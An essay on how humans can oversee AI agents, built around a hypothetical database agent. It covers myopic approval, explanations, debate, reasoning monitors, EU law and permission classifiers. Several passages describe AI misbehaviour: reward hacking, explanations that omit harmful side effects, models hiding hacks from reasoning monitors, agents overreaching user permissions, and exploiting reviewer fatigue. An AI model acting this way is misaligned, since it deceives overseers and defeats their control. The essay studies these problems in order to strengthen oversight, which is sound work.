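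MONA stops training from searching through later outcomes, but training still searches for actions that the overseer's forecast rates highly. This makes it easier to defend Wei Dai's wish to hold an AI to the same standard as people, though Christiano's worry about powerful searches still applies to whatever the overseer tends to overrate. MONA therefore removes one strong incentive to take actions whose effects the overseer doesn't understand, but it doesn't define which actions those are.

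Myopic approval also works only during training. It does not stop a trained agent from taking an action its overseer would have rated poorly, so a company that wants to block such actions after deployment still needs a person or program to check the agent's actions.

### Forecasts for the payroll database

Suppose the next payroll run is a week away, and the overseer rates Arthur's four options now. The configuration change gets a low forecast because the overseer can't see why it would help.

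| Option | Overseer's forecast | Visible value after the payroll run | Value after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the database | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Rebuild an index | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Make the configuration change | 20 | 90 | −10 |
| Carry out the migration | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An agent trained on the visible results makes the configuration change, while an agent trained on the forecasts chooses the migration. The migration is the best option, though a low-impact penalty and conservatism both discouraged it. The company keeps its backups even though the overseer knew nothing about them.

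The result depends on when payroll runs and on the administrator's forecast of 20. If payroll ran immediately, the immediate reward could include its speed, and Arthur would earn the full 90 for the configuration change in one step. The designer has to keep such measurements out of the reward or define the steps so that payroll runs in a later one. An administrator who had read an enthusiastic tip on a web forum might have forecast 95 for the same change, and MONA would then have trained Arthur to make it.

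The overseer's caution can also lead the AI to pass up a better action. Suppose the backups were never in danger, so the configuration change was worth 90. The overseer would still forecast 20, knowing no more than before, and the AI would choose the migration, which is worth 10 points less to the company.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent won't learn strategies that people can't follow, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent. They write that it would be difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to find Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent also earns less of the measured reward than an ordinary agent, "almost by definition", because only the ordinary agent tries to maximise the total.

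Less measured reward doesn't always mean less useful work. In the loan experiment, the agent trained with MONA lost more than half the measured reward, but the designers hadn't wanted it to earn the reward it lost. In the coding experiment, the agent with the lower score wrote the better programs. But a developer who looks only at measured reward will think the MONA agent is worse in both experiments. Good tests not used in training can show whether its work is actually worse, but developers are most likely to need MONA for work where they have no such tests.

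An agent under this restriction can still do better than people. Suppose an action's foresight approval is the total later reward an expert could expect if they took over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA, with perfect optimization, then performs at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert did the rest, but it then repeats this process instead of handing over. With perfect forecasts of what the best possible agent could achieve, MONA would perform as well as that agent. An agent can also work faster than its overseer, and can find a new approach as long as the overseer understands why it is useful.

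The experiments offer some support for this. The coding tests were checked by the same model that was being trained, and the agent still improved on the hidden tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent had instructions to program badly and the checker didn't, and because some of the reward came from running the code.

A longer planning horizon usually recovers some of the lost performance, but not always. In one small example from the paper, an agent that counts only the next reward ends up with 91 points, while an agent that counts the next two takes another path and ends up with −91. So the designer can't assume that each increase in the horizon will help.

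Good forecasts also take work. For an important decision, the overseer could commission a research project on a single action, since training can use ratings prepared in advance. To rate millions of steps, developers would need a model that predicts the overseer's ratings, and performance can fall sharply when that model is poor, as it did for Heath's agent. Ngo considered the handicap large in any case, because a business idea is much easier to judge after someone has tried it than when someone first proposes it.

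In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time and to put more effort into monitoring first, because people could still detect and patch most hacks before these did serious harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

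## Requiring the AI to explain its actions

With myopic approval, the payroll overseer gave the configuration change a low forecast because they couldn't see why it would help. They could have asked Arthur, the AI, to explain it. Arthur may have a good reason for an unfamiliar action, and an overseer who hears it can approve useful things they would never have thought of. Patients expect surgeons to explain what they do, and some laws give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

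In his exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai suggested that the agent explain its reasons for each action, and that the overseer use the explanation as a hint when judging the action. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, which an agent seeking approval has no reason to give. He also argued that an agent can know something because of complicated patterns in its training data, and that a hint may not be enough to pass that knowledge on. Even if the agent could offer explanations, he didn't think that rewarding it for convincing its overseer would obviously lead to good behaviour.

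### A true explanation with a gap in it

Suppose Arthur truthfully explains that the configuration change keeps more of the payroll records in memory, so the database reads from its disks less often, and that payroll ran much faster in a trial. Nobody mentions the backups. The overseer checks the explanation, sees why the change works, and raises their forecast for it from 20 to 90. The forecast for the migration is still 80, so Arthur makes the configuration change, and the company ends up with −10 instead of 80.

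If the change had been harmless, accepting the same explanation would have gained the company 10 points, because the change would really have been worth 90. So the company loses 90 points by accepting an explanation like this one when there is hidden damage, and gains 10 when there isn't. Accepting such explanations is worthwhile only if fewer than one such change in ten does hidden damage.

Arthur may have left out the backups because he didn't know about them. If he did know, he had a reason to omit them, because mentioning the damage would have cut his reward from 90 to −10. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a task with the same conflict between honesty and reward. A model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases, then list as many reasons as it could why each link might be invalid. A second model read both the links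 and the criticisms, and rewarded the links it judged valid. In one example, an honest answer linked "deep" to "nowhere" through "down" and noted that "down nowhere" was not a standard phrase. Reinforcement learning produced models that often called their links valid instead, despite instructions to look for flaws.

### "Understanding" as something to aim at

The limited AI in Yudkowsky's story is meant to avoid this problem by thinking in concepts that have reasonably short descriptions in its operators' language. The operators could then inspect any part of its internal work and see what it meant. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that has a plan no human can follow and sends its operators a string of words chosen to put their brains into a state defined as "understanding". He considers this an obvious danger, to be avoided if at all possible.

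His worry applies to any measure of understanding that the AI's reward depends on. Suppose Arthur earns a point each time the overseer presses a button to show that they have understood an explanation. Training will favour whatever gets the button pressed. A short, confident story about memory and disks will probably do better than an accurate account that includes six doubts, even though the overseer would learn more from reading the doubts. Similarly, the human simulator in the diamond problem gives whatever answer people would believe.

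Yudkowsky's remedy is hard to apply to current AI systems because nobody chooses the concepts a neural network learns. Most other proposals assume that the AI will write its explanations for an audience, and are meant to change what it gains by doing so.

### Paying for confessions

One early idea was to reward the agent with the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. This works badly when an informative explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the bonus is worth up to 30 points. Arthur scores highest, at 90, by proposing the configuration change and saying nothing. If he also explained the damage, he would score −10 + 30 = 20. Proposing the migration might score 85, since the staff already understand it and he has little to explain.

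In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, but with knowledge of all the agent's past explanations. The bonus rewards only information that is new to the overseer. The first time Arthur proposes the configuration change and explains the damage, he earns 90 + 30 = 120, more than he can get any other way. The second time, the overseer already knows about the backups, so the change earns −10 and the explanation earns nothing. Arthur then does better by proposing the migration. Training treats each decision separately, so he loses nothing by revealing a trick he could have used again. The company can also give the reward without carrying out the change.

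For this to work, an explanation has to help the overseer judge other actions of the same kind. If Arthur says only that this setting on this server damages the backups, he can later propose a different setting that does the same thing. The overseer can recognise any setting that would do this damage if he explains that the backups need certain records and are ruined when the database stops saving them. Testing whether the overseer can judge other actions is better than asking whether they feel that they understand, because it depends on what they can do after hearing the explanation.

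Saunders lists several weaknesses in this approach. The agent earns a high reward only once for each type of explanation, which makes explaining hard to learn. It may be able to use a trick well before it can explain it, and during that time nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Some tricks may have no general explanation at all. An overseer who can't test confessions might also reward invented ones, and the agent can't confess to damage it doesn't know about.

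### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A different approach is to train an AI to write explanations that are easy to check. OpenAI tried this with prover-verifier games. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a solution as legible if people accept it when it is right and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong solutions.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a language model trained on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before this training.

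The game adds a verifier, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The large model, called the prover, is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In its helpful role the solutions must actually be correct, and in its sneaky role they must be incorrect. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on the latest solutions of both kinds, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

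Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people got better and faster at judging its solutions, although humans had rated none of its solutions during training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's.

But the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved 60% of the school arithmetic problems and the other model solved 80%.

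Some of the loss may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another, the translator, to write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right alone and 56.9% with a translator, while a prover trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of its write-ups supported a wrong answer.

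A write-up of this kind doesn't describe how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which is an account of the model's actual reasoning, and argue that being able to check correctness matters more when the stakes are high. This is reasonable in mathematics, where how a solution was found doesn't affect whether it is correct. But a sound argument that a database change will make payroll run faster doesn't show what the change will do to everything else. The training also relied on problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for which configuration changes are harmless.

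### A second AI that looks for objections

Someone other than an action's advocate could tell the overseer why it is bad. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, and each earns reward by winning. If a second AI earned reward for talking the overseer out of Arthur's proposals, it would have good reason to mention the backups.

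There is good evidence that a critic helps a judge more than further argument for an answer does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged whether the answers were right. When the answering model also argued for its answer, judges became more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones.

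The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judges checked the work much less often when they had a critic. They summarised its objections instead of testing them.

Debate helped people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

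Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for approving anything dangerous. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a different question on the same topic, which is close to Saunders's test of whether an explanation generalizes. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

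The problem is harder in training, because rewards from a judge push the AI to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

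These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its objections kept getting longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. But the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real objections that need more than 150 words.

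In the payroll case, a critic makes it safer to accept Arthur's explanations. If the critic catches half of the harmful changes and never causes the overseer to reject a good one, accepting the explanations is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 18% of the proposed changes do hidden damage. Without a critic, the limit is 10%. The critic can catch the harmful changes only if it has information about the backups or suggests testing them. A critic made from the same model as Arthur may have no more information than Arthur does.

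### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a critic who knows that an argument is wrong may be unable to show where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by saying that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could use that ability to find the factors, which is far too hard. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can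 say the same about the honest side's proof. A judge would probably see through this case, since checking whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

Suppose Arthur supports a proposal with 200 statements, one of which is false and invalidates the argument. An overseer who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

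*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by changing the opponent's job. The prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable. The estimator then wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the error.

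Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The procedure rejects true claims supported only by unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish these claims from false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

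*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this and gave an example of what stability means. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. A debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed, and an opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error among them would overturn the argument, and the opponent might have to check all 50. In the new procedure, the opponent can win just by showing that an argument is this fragile.

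The general measure is a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case. If claims break down into smaller ones through d levels, an honest opponent has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false statement simple enough for a person to judge. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is one in 1,024. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would almost certainly expose the lie, whereas checking everything would mean judging over nine billion claims at the lowest level, with 99 at each branch. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual claim, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and using the answers.

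These results are strong, but they don't fit safety claims well. "This change will damage nothing" is true only if the change spares the backups, the tax records and everything else. If there are 200 systems, one false statement would overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 200. Arthur could offer more robust evidence, such as several successful attempts to restore the company's data after a trial of the change, but only if somebody has thought of the backups.

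The theory also assumes that people can easily confirm that the smaller claims, if true, would settle the larger one. For the configuration change, they would have to confirm that the list of 200 systems is complete. Christiano's original objection was that no overseer can do this. Debate can help an overseer find a false statement on the list, but the overseer still has to judge whether anything is missing from it.

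### Reading the reasoning instead of asking for it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it without asking for an explanation. If this reasoning doesn't affect the reward, the model gains nothing by making it persuasive, unlike with an explanation written for approval.

Google accidentally tested what happens when a model's reasoning affects its reward. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a similar run without the penalty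 on reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. For a similar reason, Kirchner and colleagues thought it might be better to train a separate model to write up solutions than to put pressure on the reasoning itself.

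A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers leave it alone. Besides the word-chain task, Biddulph and Carroll rewarded a model for agreeing with users' delusions, but only when the users trusted AI uncritically. The model learned to tell the users apart, and its reasoning rarely gave the real reason it treated them differently. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks simple enough to need no written reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about complicated schemes that a model has to work out in writing.

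They had more success with a method that leaves the model unchanged and repeatedly rewrites its instructions to increase the reward. Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the hacking and improved the work. This kind of explanation is attractive because the text actually drives the behaviour and an overseer can edit it. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers had asked the model doing the rewriting to look for hacks.

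Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet. Some reasoning may never be written out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models.

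The overseer could instead examine the model's internal activity, using tools that translate activations into English. So far, the evidence that these tools work comes mainly from tests where the researchers already knew the answer.

### Why Arthur chose it and what it will do

Suppose these tools could give the overseer a perfect record of Arthur's decision. The record might show that he considered four options, estimated how fast payroll would run after each, and chose the fastest. That would fully explain his choice, but it wouldn't mention the backups, because they played no part in the decision.

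The same is true of any unforeseen effect, because an effect the agent didn't foresee can't have influenced its choice. A perfect record of the agent's reasoning would be very valuable for exposing an agent that knew about the damage and went ahead anyway, but it wouldn't reveal damage the agent had missed. Conversely, an engineer who knows which records the backups need can predict the damage without knowing why Arthur proposed the change.

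An overseer who wants to know what an action will do should ask for predictions as well as reasons. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano want a model that recommends a plan for its predicted consequences to report those consequences to people. Predictions have a practical advantage over reasons because people can compare predictions with what happens.

For example, the overseer could have Arthur list everything he expects the configuration change to alter, then try the change on a copy of the database. Suppose the copy saves fewer records than before, and this isn't on the list. Even an overseer who doesn't know that the backups need those records can see that Arthur left something out, and so has a good reason to refuse the change. I think this is the most useful way to demand an explanation, because it can reveal the AI's ignorance as well as its dishonesty. It works only for effects that show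 up in the trial and that somebody measures.

### Decisions that are hard to justify

Strictly requiring explanations also rules out good decisions that nobody can explain in a way the overseer can follow. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write a step-by-step argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. For example, an experienced administrator may recognize from hundreds of similar cases that a slow database needs an index rebuilt. If asked to explain, they might have to construct an argument that had little to do with how they knew.

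An AI trained on far more examples than any administrator has seen will have more knowledge of this sort. Arthur might recognise a failing disk from a pattern across thousands of measurements, and the overseer could follow each measurement without seeing the pattern. If Arthur must justify replacing the disk by argument alone, he has to wait until the fault is obvious or offer a simpler reason that isn't the real one. Training would favour the simpler reason if the overseer found it convincing.

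The overseer could let the AI cite its record instead of explaining an action, such as 95 correct warnings out of its last 100. But the overseer would then be relying on precedent, and a record of finding bad disks is no evidence about a configuration change.

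## Human approval in law and in deployed agents

Somebody who has heard an explanation from Arthur, the AI in the payroll case, still has to decide whether to let him go ahead. Lawmakers and software companies have had to settle what that person must understand, and neither group requires the person to understand every effect.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

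*Article 14*, the European Commission's current text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

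These requirements concern the system rather than the effects of each action. An administrator could know that Arthur is good at speeding up databases and bad at predicting side effects, read his proposal correctly, have a stop button within reach, and still approve the configuration change without knowing about the backups. The lawmakers' choice is reasonable, since nobody could comply with a duty to understand every effect, but it lets an overseer satisfy Article 14 and still approve harmful actions. Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to Arthur, because tuning a database isn't a high-risk use.

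Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the earlier dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The regulation's stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

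The Act also gives people affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, under the European Commission's *Article 86*. The decision must rely on an Annex III system, with some exceptions, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably has little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply.

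An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

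The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

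This is a good standard for someone who wants to contest a decision, but it is less useful to someone who has to approve an action. Arthur could explain that he would have chosen the migration if the configuration change had been worth less than 80. That explanation would be short, true and easy to understand, but it would not mention the backups.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer. In March 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code normally asked the user to approve every file change and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic introduced an automated alternative that month. Manual approval comes close to the rule, since a person sees each action beforehand and can refuse it.

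Users rarely refuse an approval prompt. They accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. These high rates could just mean that the agent mostly proposes sensible actions. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance. Many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

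*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. It also mentions anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt always shows the agent's choice first. Attackers could exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

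Reading an approval prompt carefully isn't enough if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a programmer can understand that "python3 setup.py" runs a script called setup.py without knowing what the script does.

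### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how well people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

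Anthropic makes the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the experiment mainly measured whether people were reading the prompts. But the configuration change in the payroll case looks harmless, and someone could read the whole prompt and still miss the problem.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. The classifier checks most other actions against more than twenty rules, including rules about destroying data, disabling logs and changing shared systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding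 agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own reasons so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the developers included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. At least for this overseer, withholding the agent's explanation seems to work better than requiring one.

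In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the code's history.

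So the classifier's decision depends heavily on whether the user authorised an action, and authorisation is another stand-in for understanding. If the company told Arthur to change whatever settings would speed up payroll, the configuration change would be authorised even though nobody understood it. The classifier might well block the migration that staff can follow line by line if the company only asked for a faster payroll. Anthropic's log of agents going too far includes attempted migrations on a live database.

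### What reviewers catch

Suppose a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

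Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested reviewers on cases like this. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group saw a different display:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
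|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The statement of the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were too small to be sure. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 forbidden requests with either the statement or the log. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because bad requests are rarer in ordinary work and people get used to saying yes.

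For the invoices, the statement shows the reviewer that the agent built the attachment from the full records. Software produces this information by recording which files the agent used to make which others, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. But the statement covers only the kinds of effect that the software tracks. If nobody has entered which records the backups need, the statement about the configuration change won't mention the backups.

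Other research gives mixed evidence on whether explanations help. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, unless the explanations make its claims easier to check. They also cite an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but gave them false confidence. Similarly, in the debate experiments, hearing one AI argue for an answer didn't make people more accurate. An explanation seems to help a reviewer when it points to something they can quickly verify. Otherwise, it may mostly make them more likely to agree.

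Reviewers also approve actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the user's requests.

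One group of participants reviewed every action and approved 40% of the seven. For another group, a model first decided which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly referred all seven to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action individually. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

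Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group that set rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. But people find it hard to refuse an unrequested action that looks helpful, and the configuration change is such an action.

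### Longer tasks and tired reviewers

METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. If an agent asked for one approval for every five minutes of that human work, a 27-hour task would produce 324 prompts. At 33 seconds each, reviewing them would take about three hours, still much less than doing the task by hand. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and this reviewer would have 274 more to check after the first 50.

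Asking about more actions can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer gets tired. Its results come from a mathematical model rather than a study of reviewers, but the figures from Anthropic's experiment show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the reviewer sees all 500 actions, they catch 0.6 dangerous ones on average. If a filter selects 50 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, they catch about 1.4, though most of the dangerous actions still get through.

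### Reviewing by stakes and reversibility

The natural solution is to save people's attention for actions that could do serious or permanent damage. Software practitioners already do this to some extent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely they supervise agents depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle all his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of other people's code himself. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

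People also seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Still, an overseer can judge a plan as a whole, which helps with the problem of choosing the right step size.

A company that can fully undo an action also doesn't have to foresee all of its effects. It can try the action, see what happens and undo it if necessary. This answers part of Christiano's objection, because it allows for effects that nobody has thought of. But somebody has to notice the harm while it can still be undone, which is unlikely with the backups.

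Selective review is difficult because someone has to sort the actions first, which already requires foreseeing their effects. One common error Anthropic describes is an agent treating something as a private test copy when other people are using it. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they could do, using only their descriptions. Simulated rules forbidding each type of action failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave inconsistent answers about the type of action for five of them. The invoice request would also pass most tests for low stakes, since it sends an ordinary-looking file to an approved person.

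A system can instead treat missing information as a reason to refuse, which brings it closer to the original rule. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that blocks an action if it breaks the user's instructions, or if the records are too incomplete to tell. With one of the agents they tested, the monitor cut runs that caused forbidden effects from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 instead of 104 out of 120. When some records were missing, it completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

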